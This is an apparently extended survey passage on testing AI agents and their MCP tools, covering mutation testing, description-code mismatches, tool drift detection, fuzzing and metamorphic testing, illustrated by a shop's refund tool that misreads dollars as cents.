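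The safety criterion detected a fault only when a forbidden call went through. It detected 116 mutants that permitted a forbidden call and 61 that gave an agent the wrong tool. By design, it missed everything else, including a workflow that no longer worked at all. But it can detect faults that ordinary task tests miss. If a developer accidentally allows the question agent to change seats, a task test about baggage will still pass, because the agent answers correctly and has no reason to change a seat.

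Detection rates varied widely between mutation operators. Under the outcome criterion, smoke tests detected every mutant in which an agent lost access to a tool, 73% of those with a broken tool and 38% of those with cleared instructions. Task tests, which use only one tool per agent, detected 26% of the mutants with a broken tool.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh highlight deleted restrictions as the hardest fault to detect, with scores between 19% and 28%. They say this is because the deletion gives an agent a new ability it seldom uses. But in their set-up, deleting a restriction does not make the tool callable, and none of these mutants led to a forbidden call. The deletion mostly changed whether the harness recorded a blocked attempt. Mutants that do permit the forbidden call are more dangerous, and smoke tests detected 62% of them under the outcome criterion.

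Real test suites might detect fewer mutants with the same requests, because the researchers compared every mutant's trace with the original's, while a developer's task test often checks only the final answer. With only three runs, some mutants may also count as detected simply because the model happened to behave differently. *AgentAssay* proposes a stricter rule under which a change in the pass rate must be both large enough to matter and statistically significant. This takes many more runs for each combination of mutant and test.

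### Do inserted faults stand for real ones?

Mutation testing is useful only if tests that detect small artificial faults also detect the faults people make. Research on ordinary software is divided on this. Kahani and Bagherzadeh cite studies in which the mutation score was a good proxy for finding real faults. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites a large analysis in which the score was only weakly related to finding real faults among test suites of the same size. A bigger suite tends to detect more faults of both kinds, so the mutation score can rise along with the number of real faults found without being a good measure of it.

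For agents, the best available evidence is the comparison of test generators by Xiong and colleagues. HarnessTester came first in both mutation score and historical bugs found, but a developer choosing between the tools by mutation score would have underestimated its lead. Its gain in mutation score was less than twice that of its competitors, while it found more than twenty times as many bugs. On OpenClaw, it killed 185 additional mutants and its best competitor 147, out of nearly 47,000, which looks like a tie. Yet it detected ten of OpenClaw's historical bugs and the competitor two. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the two experiments gave the generators different targets.

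A mutation tool alters existing code, but many real faults are cases that the code doesn't handle. The Browser Use code, for example, had no case for nested lists. Tests could kill every mutant of the existing cases without including a nested list.

Another reason is that general mutation tools change the harness, not the model's behaviour. The agent-reactive bugs that Chen and colleagues collected appear only when the model also produces a trigger, such as an empty message. A test suite with tidy mock responses could reach a high mutation score without containing an empty message. The workflow operators are closer to mistakes that developers might make when editing a configuration, but the paper does not measure how often developers make each one.

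Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, the same tests score 26.09% when the total includes mutants in code that no test runs, and 41.38% when it excludes them. The 33.60% average for the ten agents includes these mutants.

### A high score for a wrong assumption

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes to the current program, even if the program is wrong. A test that enforces incorrect behaviour can therefore raise the mutation score. For example, the shop's integration test checks that the agent sends 25, although the tool takes amounts in cents. If a mutant multiplied the amount by 100 before passing it on, customers would get the right refund, but the test would fail and the mutation score would go up.

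The tool description caused that mismatch, and the harness study did not measure tool descriptions. A description is input to the model and doesn't depend on the model's output, so it isn't model-dependent harness code. The shop's tests could kill every mutant in its harness and in `refund_order`, and the shop could still refund 25 cents. None of the fourteen workflow operators makes a tool description false either, although one renames a tool and two alter an agent's instructions.

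*AgentAssay* includes an operator that adds misleading information to a tool's description or schema. If the test used a real model, this operator could show whether the shop's tests would detect a change from "in cents" to "in dollars". It could not reveal a unit that was missing from the start, because the incomplete description would serve as the correct version in the tests.

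## Do tool descriptions match what the tools do?

Comparing a tool's description with its code can reveal a unit that was missing from the start. Any developer with the code can do this for a single tool. In 2026, two groups of researchers did it for thousands of MCP tools, using language models for most of the reading.

### What the model takes on trust

Because a model never sees a tool's code, the description is a contract between the tool's author and the model. It has to explain what the schema doesn't, such as when to use the tool, what the inputs mean and what side effects the tool has. MCP has no built-in way to check that the description is accurate.

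A tool description can fail as a contract because it is incomplete, too narrow or false. The mug shop's "Refund a customer's order by the given amount" is true but incomplete, because it doesn't give the unit. If `refund_order` also closed the customer's account, the description would be too narrow, because the tool would do more than the description covers. The description would be false if it mentioned a confirmation email that the code didn't send.

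Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give a formal definition. They write Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for its side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. A tool T is inconsistent if

DCI(T) = (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim)

where "claim" refers to the description and "act" to the code. The first condition covers any difference in function, in either direction. The second covers only side effects that the description leaves out, so a warning about an effect that never occurs wouldn't count.

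The missing unit does not fit this definition well. The shop's description and code agree that the tool refunds an order, so a checker might well find no mismatch. The nearest category is "ambiguous functionality", which the researchers illustrate with the description "Process local files."

### Reading descriptions against code

Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a detector that examines tools without running them. For each tool, it collects the name, schema and description that a model would receive. It then gathers the code behind the tool, following calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and picks out operations that could have side effects, such as network requests.

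A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the code. It misses many problems when the prompt asks whether the two are consistent and reports too many when the prompt asks whether they are inconsistent, so DCIChecker uses both prompts. If the answers differ, even only about the type of inconsistency, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to weigh the two explanations. The researchers labelled 400 real tools by hand to test how well this works.

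| Prompts used | Share of flagged tools that were inconsistent | Share of inconsistent tools flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent?" only | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| "Inconsistent?" only | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Both, with a third to settle disagreements | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The 97.46% recall is too high for tools in general. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools reviewed, but it flags only about one tool in nine overall. Among the 200 tools it had passed, the reviewers found five inconsistencies. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools among all 15,123 that it passed, compared with roughly 1,830 that it flagged correctly. It would therefore find about 83% of inconsistent tools. This estimate is based on only five missed cases, but it is probably closer to the true recall than 97.46%.

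The full dataset contains 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%) as inconsistent with their descriptions, and 775 servers (35.00%) had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description at all. The Python software kit uses the comment at the top of a function if the developer doesn't supply a description, so a tool has no description when both are missing. DCIChecker flagged 11.20% of the 17,030 tools that had a description to check.

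The 8.27% of servers with three or more flagged tools contain 60.30% of the inconsistencies. In the most common type, which accounts for 35.40% of cases, the description includes a function that the code lacks.

A real tool that submits orders to the MAX exchange has a description saying that a prompt asks for explicit user approval before the order is sent. The code sends the order without any such prompt. A model that relies on the description could reasonably leave the request for approval to the tool. A unit test that checks whether the order arrives would pass. To expose the fault, a test would have to withhold approval and check that nothing reaches the exchange. The description may refer to the approval prompt that some host applications show before a tool call, but the tool may run in a host without one.

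In other cases, a tool described as a weather forecast tool fetched exchange rates, and a converter for "local" PDF files uploaded them to an outside service. Such faults rarely produce an error message, which may be one reason documentation faults make up only a small share of bug reports about MCP servers.

### How common are poor descriptions?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for a wider range of problems in the 10,831 MCP servers they had collected by March 2025. They call these problems "description smells", after "code smells", the programmers' term for signs of poor quality in code. The table lists eight of their 18 categories.

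| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tool name that other tools also use | 7,894 |
| Confusing account of what the tool does | 3,572 |
| Wrong meaning for a parameter | 3,449 |
| No description of the return value | 3,093 |
| No indication of when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Irrelevant details | 2,904 |
| Parameter with no description | 1,285 |
| Function that does not exist | 572 |

The mug example is closest to the cases where a description gives a parameter the wrong meaning, although the shop's description gives no meaning at all. Leaving out what a tool returns can cause similar errors. The agent that added up only the first 50 orders had no warning that `list_orders` returns its results in pages.

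Wang and colleagues count the 7,894 repeated names as 73% of their servers. If the other figures also count servers, 32% of the servers described a parameter's meaning incorrectly and 29% lacked a return description.

These counts are less reliable than those from DCIChecker. An older and smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the labels, and the paper doesn't report how accurately it did so. The prompt also told the model to look for problems, and that kind of question produced too many flags in the other study. The two studies also disagree about how common false claims are. Wang and colleagues count 572 cases of functions that don't exist, while Shi and colleagues found about 675 tools with such claims in a fifth as many servers. Some of the difference may come from how each group defined its categories.

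Both groups compared text with code. ToolFuzz, which a later section covers, tests descriptions by running the agent.

### Do better descriptions change what an agent does?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether description quality affects which tool a model picks. They formed ten groups of five real servers that do the same job, such as managing files or calendars. In each group, they removed the smells from one server's descriptions and left the other four unchanged. GPT-4o-mini then chose a server for each of 1,000 requests. It picked the rewritten one 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

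The paper does not report how often the model picked the same servers before the rewrite, so part of the 72% could reflect a preference the model already had. The experiment also ended once the model chose a server, so it did not measure whether the agent completed the task. A false description could get a tool chosen just as often as an accurate one, and an author whose tool competes with four others has some reason to exaggerate.

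*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) measured task success instead. It used simple tasks, such as fetching the weather or computing the area of a polygon, with parts of the tools' documentation removed. In one version, each tool had a meaningless name and an accurate description of its function, but no information about its parameters. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini repeatedly called these tools without arguments and completed none of the tasks. With full documentation, the success rate was 95%.

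This is an extreme case, because most real schemas at least list the parameters. When the tools kept their parameter names, further work on the documentation added almost nothing. That supports the earlier suggestion to rename the shop's parameter `amount_cents`.

The researchers also tried to repair the documentation automatically with a method called ToolObserver. An agent attempts the task, then a second model reads the record of calls, results and errors and rewrites the tool descriptions. The agent tries again with the new descriptions, and the cycle repeats until the second model makes no more changes. For the tools without parameter information, this took two to three rounds on average and raised the success rate from zero to 86%.

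Refining the descriptions worked less well when the tools gave no errors to learn from. In a chess environment, GPT-5 had to choose among four programs that suggest moves, each specialised in a different stage of the game. It chose the best program in 23.5% of cases without descriptions, in 40.1% with descriptions refined from earlier games, and in 64.4% with accurate ones. On one of the search tasks, refinement raised accuracy from 21.8% to 22.1%, while accurate descriptions gave 27.8%. Refinement closed about a twentieth of that gap, although Hallinan and colleagues call it a significant portion.

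`refund_order` returns no errors either. If the agent sent 25 and received "success", the second model might well add to the description that the amount is in dollars. For the chess and search tools, the researchers gave the second model the correct answers or another measure of success during training. The shop would need something similar, such as the payment service's record of the amount refunded.

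Making a tool's description longer does not always help. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) examined 399 pieces of developer feedback on MCP and found a recurring complaint that tools fail to run because their descriptions are too long. In some cases the prompt reached about 11,700 tokens (pieces of words), 40% of them MCP instructions.

### How quickly published descriptions change

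Even an accurate description can become outdated. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how often text changes in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers. The data cover 19,099 servers across 120 snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026.

| Period | Servers whose description changed | Servers with a change in any field |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.32% | 11.87% |
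| 60 days | 5.52% | 16.30% |
| 89 days | 6.85% | 19.11% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable, because few servers were in the registry long enough to measure longer periods. The "description" is a blurb of at most 100 characters about the whole server. Bharti did not observe individual tools' descriptions, schemas or behaviour, so the rate of change for an agent's tools may be higher or lower.

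Three quarters of the servers never changed their entry, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Bharti simulated rechecking only servers that had changed before, with enough capacity to recheck 5% of servers. Despite this concentration, the strategy caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had any earlier change to go by. About half of all description changes also occurred on servers new to the registry.

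Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and rechecking a server when its hash changes. Across the registry, this would have meant rechecking about 39 descriptions a day. An occasional check of the whole catalogue would cover new servers. Agent developers can also hash the tool definitions they tested against and rerun their tests when a hash changes.

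### When the definition changes, and when only the tool does

Suppose the shop has added "in cents" to its description, and the agent now correctly sends 2500 for the mug. If the tool's owners rename `amount` to `amount_cents`, a change called schema drift, the definition's hash changes and a call in the old form fails. If they instead switch the tool from cents to dollars without changing the definition, which is called behaviour drift, the same call becomes a request for a $2,500 refund. A check of names, types and hashes won't detect the change.

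*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) addresses the first problem. For each approved tool, a person writes a contract that records the permitted versions, the required permissions, the input schema, the strongest side effect allowed and whether a call needs confirmation. It also contains a hash of the approved API specification, the file that documents the service behind the tool. Before each call, the program runs up to ten checks against the contract and returns one of four decisions for the harness to carry out: block the call, hold it for review, allow it with a warning, or allow it.

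Gupta wrote 35 unsafe calls and ten safe ones. ToolContractGate caught all the unsafe calls and allowed all the safe ones. It blocked 29 of the unsafe calls, held three for review and gave warnings for three. A check of the input schema alone caught eight of the 35. The average decision took 0.18 milliseconds.

The perfect score mainly shows that the checks work as designed, because the unsafe calls closely match what the checks look for. For example, three of the calls name an outdated version, and one of the ten checks compares versions. None of the calls tests the hash of the specification, so turning that check off did not change the score. The program computes this hash only at startup, so it misses later edits until somebody restarts it. Gupta acknowledges that a tool can keep its name, schema and read-only label while the service behind it starts writing records, and that a call to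 such a tool can pass the checks.

### Comparing today's answers with stored ones

Detecting behaviour drift requires running the tool. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in four steps.

1. When a developer first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 valid inputs, called probes, and stores the responses.
2. It removes details that change every time, such as timestamps.
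3. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID resends a secret random selection of the probes.
4. It compares the new responses with the stored ones and refuses the tool if they differ too much.

The comparison gives each pair of responses a distance d between 0 (identical) and 1, then takes the average:

distance = (1/m) · Σ d(new response to probe i, stored response to probe i)

where m is the number of probes. If a change affects a share φ of the possible inputs, the chance that at least one random probe reveals it is 1 − (1 − φ)^m. For a change that affects 5% of inputs, the chance is 34% with eight probes and 81% with 32.

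ProbeID allows for tools whose answers vary naturally, so it may not refuse a tool over one differing response. In one test, the researchers altered the response to one input in twenty, and 14 of 22 altered tools passed even when ProbeID used every stored probe. After seeing this result, the researchers added a stricter rule, which refused every altered tool whose responses differed from the stored ones by more than the tool's usual variation.

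They also tested ProbeID with an agent on 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use MCP servers. They replaced some tools with versions that had the same description but returned altered values. They also sent each of the agent's calls to the original tool and compared the results to find the wrong values.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
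| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Task success according to the benchmark | 100% | 100% |

The benchmark's success score stayed at 100% throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed both the altered tools and the improvement. All the remaining wrong values came from two tools. One returns information about tensors (arrays of numbers) that the agent created earlier in the session. The probes referred to a tensor that did not exist, so they never reached the altered code. The other tool's schema allowed only seven distinct probes, none of which revealed the change.

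The researchers also re-sent the same probes to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although the server versions stayed the same. Three were weather tools reporting new conditions, and one recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The other three worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation brought in a newer version of another software package. None of the changes appears malicious, and most would probably not matter to an agent. Somebody should therefore check a tool after a refusal rather than assume it is broken.

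ProbeID would not help much with `refund_order`. Each probe would issue a refund, so the shop would need a test account. ProbeID also misses effects that don't appear in the response, such as the amount of money moved. It treats the first recorded behaviour as correct, so a tool that doesn't match its description when it is approved will keep passing as long as its behaviour doesn't change.

### What protocol conformance tests cover

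Other tests check whether messages between agents and servers follow the MCP specification. They cover which fields a message must contain, what values those fields may have, and which messages one side may send at a given point. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the official Python and TypeScript software kits, which many MCP servers use to read and check messages.

MCPGuard compares the specification's machine-readable schema with the checks in each kit. For rules that exist only in prose, a language model reads the relevant code and looks for missing checks. A second stage then tests each suspected gap, usually by sending the kit an invalid message to see whether the kit accepts it. This stage is essential for the prose rules, since only five of the 39 gaps flagged by the language model were confirmed.

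The researchers confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. For example, the specification limits a value called `costPriority` to between 0 and 1, but the Python kit accepted 1001. Both kits passed all 42 applicable checks in the project's official conformance tests, which revealed none of the gaps. Those tests mostly send valid messages to a running server, so they seldom check whether a kit rejects invalid ones. The gaps also occur in deployed software. Sun and colleagues sent a malformed web address to 32 public servers in the opening exchange, and all 32 accepted it.

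Conformance tests don't check whether a tool does what its description claims. The MAX exchange tool could receive a valid call, submit the order without approval, return a valid response and still pass every protocol check.

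## Can automatically generated requests expose wrong assumptions?

Most tests find a fault only if somebody thinks of an input that triggers it. The shop's developers would have found the pagination fault if they had tested a customer with more than 50 orders, but they had no reason to choose one. Several groups of researchers have therefore built programs that write requests, run the agent on them and look for signs of a fault. A language model can write thousands of requests in an afternoon, but it is harder to recognise wrong answers when nobody has written down what the agent should have said.

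### Why random text does not work

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. AFL, a fuzzer, randomly changes some of the bytes in an example file and runs the program on the result. This works well for software that reads images or network messages, because such software tries to process whatever it receives.

In an agent, the input reaches the tool only through a language model. If a fuzzer sent the shop's agent "rfnd}}8%1182~", the model would probably ask what the customer meant, and `refund_order` would never run. A failure on such a message would also reveal little about ordinary use. A good test request has to resemble something a customer might write and lead the model to call the tool.

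Telling a language model to write difficult requests isn't enough to expose wrong assumptions. When Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o this job in *ToolFuzz*, its requests included finding the nearest time machine rental and the nearest Hogwarts School of Witchcraft and Wizardry. An agent's failure to find either place doesn't reveal a fault worth fixing.

The program ToolFuzz tests one tool at a time and looks for faults in the tool's description. It has two procedures, one to find requests that make the tool return an error and one to find requests that get a wrong answer.

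### Requests that make a tool fail

The procedure for errors has four steps.

1. A fuzzer calls the tool directly, without a model, and tries many values until some of them cause an error. It takes the values from Faker, a library that generates invented but realistic data.
2. ToolFuzz tells the agent to call the tool with exactly such a value. The agent has the tool's description, so this step checks whether the description would lead the model to refuse or correct the value.
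3. A language model writes requests that a user might plausibly make and that should lead the agent to use the value.
4. The agent handles each request, and ToolFuzz records whether the tool returns an error.

One tool that the researchers wrote for their experiments searches a mailbox. It accepts only six labels, including INBOX and SPAM, but the description of the parameter doesn't list them. If a user asks for an email about taxes with the label "finance", the description gives the model no indication that this label will fail. A developer can fix this by adding the six labels to the description or, better, to the schema as the only allowed values.

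Every error this procedure reports did occur, so Milev and colleagues write that it produces no false alarms. But the description is not necessarily the cause of an error. Many of the errors in their results came from web requests, which can also fail because the service is overloaded or has blocked the tester.

### Requests that mean the same thing

A tool that returns a wrong answer usually gives no error, so the second procedure compares the agent's behaviour across several versions of one request. In the paper's example, a map tool's description says it can find places by name and gives "libraries in San Francisco" as a sample query, but doesn't explain which other wordings work.

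A language model turns this description into a template with gaps for a venue and a city. It then fills each gap with synonyms, such as "libraries", "public libraries" and "city libraries" for the venue, and "SF", "San Francisco" and "San Francisco CA" for the city. Combining them gives up to nine requests that should all have the same answer. The agent handles the requests, and ToolFuzz makes three checks.

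- **Calls:** did the agent send the tool the same values every time?
- **Results:** did the tool return the same output every time?
- **Plausibility:** does the agent's answer resemble the one a language model gives without the tool? The model answers every version of the request and combines its answers into one that most of them support. A second prompt then rates the similarity on a scale from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold.

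ToolFuzz reports a group of requests only if all three checks fail, because any one check alone would raise too many false alarms. For example, a news search can return different results for identical calls, and two differently worded calls can return the same correct result.

One example of the checks uses a route tool that the researchers wrote. Across five requests for the driving distance from Paris to Lyon, the agent sent the tool three different pairs of names.

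| Names the agent sent | Requests | Distance returned |
|---|---|---|
| Paris; Lyon | 1 | 465 km |
| Paris, France; Lyon, France | 3 | 465 km |
| City of Paris; City of Lyon | 1 | 939 km |

The paper assigns the two distances to the opposite groups, but the wording of the tool's answers indicates that this is a mistake. The calls and results both differ, and 939 km is far from the model's estimate of 465 km. All five requests passed after the researchers added to the description that city names must be complete and include the country.

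ToolFuzz also found a fault in a published tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. A request for cancer papers from 2020 that use RNA technology returned one from September 2024. The agent had added "2020" to the search words, but PubMed uses a special format for dates, which the tool's description didn't mention. After the format was added to the description, the agent wrote a correct query and got a paper from 2020.

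### How many of the alarms were real?

Milev and colleagues tested 32 tools from LangChain's public collection and 35 they wrote themselves. They used 33 of their own tools to test the search for errors and only two to test the search for wrong answers. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were widely used in early 2025 but are now old. A current model might handle a vague description better, or guess more convincingly.

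No earlier method tested tool descriptions in this way, so the researchers built two simpler methods for comparison. Both use GPT-4o to write requests that should make the tool fail. One gives the model only the tool's name and description, and the other also gives it the source code.

| Search for errors | Requests tried | Requests that caused an error | Distinct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the description | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 |
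| GPT-4o with description and code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 |

ToolFuzz found about as many distinct errors as the simpler methods with only a ninth to a sixth as many requests. The smaller number matters if every request costs money or reaches somebody else's web service. The methods also found partly different errors, so a developer with enough budget could use more than one.

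The differences were much larger in the search for wrong answers. The simpler methods use a second model as a judge, which receives only the question and the agent's answer. The researchers checked every alarm by hand.

| Search for wrong answers | Requests tried | Alarms | Answer really wrong | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the description | 7,308 | 124 | 11 | 113 |
| GPT-4o with description and code | 9,701 | 178 | 15 | 163 |
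| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 | 534 |

The paper reports that ToolFuzz finds 20 times as many erroneous inputs as the simpler methods. The counts in its table show 57 times as many as the first method, 41 times as many as the second and 24 times as many as both combined, so the headline figure is cautious. But the simpler methods were weak baselines, because they raised few alarms and nine in ten of those were false.

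About 46% of ToolFuzz's alarms were false, which is its false discovery rate. A developer who reads 100 alarms would find about 54 wrong answers and waste time on the other 46 alarms.

Those 54 answers may come from only a few faults. The 622 in the table are requests, and ToolFuzz writes groups of requests with the same meaning, so one sentence missing from a tool's description can account for many of them. The manual inspection established only that the answers didn't match the requests, so the model may have misused a good description.

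Milev and colleagues tested whether the failing requests help repair tool descriptions. GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions of several tools, with or without examples of failing requests, and an agent using GPT-4o-mini then attempted new tasks.

| Tools | Original description | Best rewrite without examples | Rewrite with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
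| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

The examples clearly helped with the command line, where the original description was little more than an instruction to run commands. With the file tools, rewriting the description produced nearly all the improvement, even without examples.

### What a relation can miss

ToolFuzz's second procedure is a form of metamorphic testing, which Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way. If f is the program under test, the rule has the form

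if R(x₁, x₂), then S(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where R relates the two inputs and S relates the two outputs. For a program that squares numbers, R could be x₂ = −x₁, and S would be f(x₂) = f(x₁). A tester can apply this rule to millions of numbers without working out a single square. However, a program that returned 7 for every number would pass all of those tests.

The mug refund has the same problem. Suppose ToolFuzz writes three requests for the shop's agent: "Please refund 25 dollars for order 1182", "I'd like my $25 back for order 1182", and "My mug from order 1182 came in pieces, can you return the 25 dollars?" The agent sends the amount 25 each time, and the tool returns "success" each time. The agent then writes that 25 dollars are on their way, which matches the answer another model would predict. All three checks pass, even though the tool reads the amount as cents and refunds only 25 cents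 each time.

Milev and colleagues include the plausibility check partly because an agent can be consistently wrong. But ToolFuzz reports a group only when all three checks fail. If the calls and results agree, it reports nothing, even when the plausibility check finds that the answer is wrong. The plausibility check can therefore remove false alarms but can't catch faults that the other two checks miss. A developer who cares more about missed faults could let a poor plausibility score trigger an alarm alone, but would have more reports to read.

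A different relation would expose the refund error. A customer who buys a mug and gets a full refund should end up with the same balance as one who bought nothing. The checkout charged 25 dollars and the agent refunded 25 cents, so the balances differ by 24.75 dollars. Somebody has to think of this rule, and the test has to read the balance from the payment service, not from the agent's message. But unlike a check on one expected amount, the rule works for every product and price, and its author doesn't need to know which unit the tool uses.

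A relation can also expose the pagination fault. A customer's spending for a year should equal the sum of their spending in its two halves. Suppose `list_orders` accepts a date range and the customer with 120 orders placed 60 in each half. If the agent reads only the first page, it reports 1,250 dollars for the year and 1,250 for each half, so the halves add up to 2,500. The test fails because the two totals differ, and nobody has to calculate the correct total of 3,000.

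### False alarms in ordinary language

Rules about language are harder to apply than rules about sums. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a tool that tests language models with 36 metamorphic relations on four tasks, such as answering questions about a text and judging its sentiment. One relation is that adding random spaces to the input shouldn't change the answer.

In one example, GPT-4o read that glaciers form in an area called a cirque, then had to name features that glaciers create. The text didn't contain the answer, so the model correctly replied "unknown". With extra spaces in the text, it replied "cirque". The two answers differ, so at least one is wrong, and the test can report a fault without identifying which.

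The researchers ran 561,267 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old, and the models broke the relation in 18% of cases on average. They then read 937 of these violations. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, and Terragni puts the overall share of real faults at about 62%. That is somewhat better than the 54% for ToolFuzz's alarms, though the two studies tested different things.

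False alarms arise when a paraphrase changes the meaning, when two different answers are both acceptable, or when the program that compares answers misjudges their similarity. Comparing tool calls avoids some of these errors, because values such as order numbers can be checked for an exact match. But exact matching is too strict for free-text values. In the route example, "Paris" and "Paris, France" counted as different calls, although they led to the same distance.

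Terragni lists relations for agents as an open research problem. One candidate is that when a task allows several agents to run in any order, the order shouldn't change the final answer. Terragni advises developers to choose five to ten relations that suit their system, run them after each update to it and check whether the failure rate changes. A steady share of false alarms matters less here because the developer compares each run with the previous one.

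### Choosing requests from the tool's interface

ToolFuzz varies the wording of a request but has no systematic way to choose what to request. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), later renamed *TAI3*, derives what to request from the tool's parameters. It tests whether an agent keeps to what the user wants.

TAI3 uses a language model to divide each parameter's possible values into classes that an agent should treat alike. For the date of a bill payment, valid values include an ordinary date and 29 February in a leap year, invalid values include 30 February, and another class covers requests that omit the date. A bill-paying tool with five parameters had ten valid classes, ten invalid classes and five for missing information. TAI3 generates at least one request for each class. The agent should carry out the valid requests, reject or question the invalid ones, and ask when information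 is missing.

A tool that gives guests access to a smart lock produced a failure of each kind with GPT-4o-mini.

| The user asked for | The agent should have | The agent did |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of access from 10 a.m. the next day | Granted it | Used 29 February 2022, which doesn't exist |
| Access every week, which the tool doesn't support | Refused | Granted permanent access |
| Access "tomorrow", with no times | Asked for the times | Granted access for the whole day |

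TAI3 then rewords each request to make a mistake more likely. It may split an amount across two sentences, so that the agent has to add, or let the user hesitate between two options before choosing one. A language model discards versions that change the user's intention. To save runs, a small model scores the remaining versions by how easily it can recover the intention from the request. With u for the reworded request and I₁, I₂, … for the successive words of the intention, the score is

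score(u) = Σ log P(Iᵢ | u, I₁, …, Iᵢ₋₁)

A low score means the intention is hard for the small model to infer, so TAI3 tries the lowest-scoring requests first. It also stores descriptions of rewordings that worked and reuses them for other tools.

The researchers tested 80 tool functions with 233 parameters, in fields such as finance, healthcare and office work. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, TAI3 exposed at least one error in 55% to 74% of the classes, depending on the field and the kind of request. TAI3 tries up to five requests per class, choosing those most likely to cause an error, and a single failure is enough for the class to count. The percentages are therefore not the share of requests that fail.

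A simpler method that rewrote each request based on how the agent handled the previous one did nearly as well as TAI3. On average, it exposed errors in 55.6% of the valid classes, compared with 63.5% for TAI3, and the differences for invalid and incomplete requests were about six points. TAI3's success therefore seems to come mostly from trying several rewordings of well-chosen requests, and less from its scoring and stored strategies.

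Feng and colleagues do not report how many of the failures were false alarms, and some of their rewordings may cause them. One strategy for travel bookings replaces the travel class with vague words that suggest comfort. If the request no longer says "business class", an agent is right to ask which class the traveller wants, but the test may count the question as a failure to carry out a valid request.

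Still, some of the failures are hard to excuse. The researchers copied requests by hand into two real products. Self-Operating Computer, an open-source agent, had to answer unread emails, but it replied to one the user had already opened and told the sender the user had "decided to stay". Proxy AI, a commercial assistant, had to reply to Sarah Jones with confidential financial projections, but it sent them in a new message to an invented address for "sarah.johnson".

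TAI3 would probably mark the mug refund as correct. Its classes for an amount would include positive numbers, zero, negative numbers and a missing value. For a request to refund 25 dollars, a language model has to work out the expected call from the same description that misled the agent, so that call is likely to contain 25 too.

### Requests about things that exist

A generated request can also fail because it mentions an order that isn't in the database. The tool then returns nothing, and the test reveals little about how the tool handles real orders. *ToolSmith* (Vakudavathu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem as part of a system from IBM Research that writes tools for companies and tests those tools with an agent.

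ToolSmith writes a request with a placeholder for a value such as a user number. It then finds a function of the company's service that returns user numbers, calls it and replaces the placeholder with a real number. An agent handles the request with the new tool in a closed test environment. The test fails if the tool returns an error, if the result has the wrong format or if it contradicts the request. When a tool changes data, ToolSmith also queries the service afterwards to check whether the data changed. After a failure, ToolSmith rewrites the tool and tries again.

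The shop's tests did not check the payment service after a change. Such a check could still miss the error, because the service may record the refund as "25" with no unit, and a program looking for a refund of 25 would find one. The check helps only if the service's specification states the unit and ToolSmith applies it. The paper only briefly describes the design and does not report faults found, false alarms or costs, so how well this works is unknown.

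*SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and creates the whole situation around a request. It operates finished products using a keyboard, mouse and screenshots, so unlike TAI3 it doesn't need access to the agent's tool calls. Several specialised agents, all running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, divide the work.

The paper's running example tests how an assistant replies to email. One agent plans a message from David asking for third-quarter projections, and a request telling the assistant to reply with them. A second agent reviews the plan, notices that no projections exist, and adds some. A third sends David's message to a real Gmail account, and a fourth gives the assistant the request and records the screen. An investigator then checks the sent mail folder, and a judge assesses the evidence. The assistant had sent the right figures but signed the message with the placeholder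 "[your name]".

The judge reports a bug if the agent departs unreasonably from the expected behaviour, misreports what it did, hinders completion of the task or lowers the quality of the result, or needs an unreasonable amount of help from the user. These criteria cover more than errors in tool calls, and they leave room for interpretation. A later section discusses how far to trust a model as a judge.

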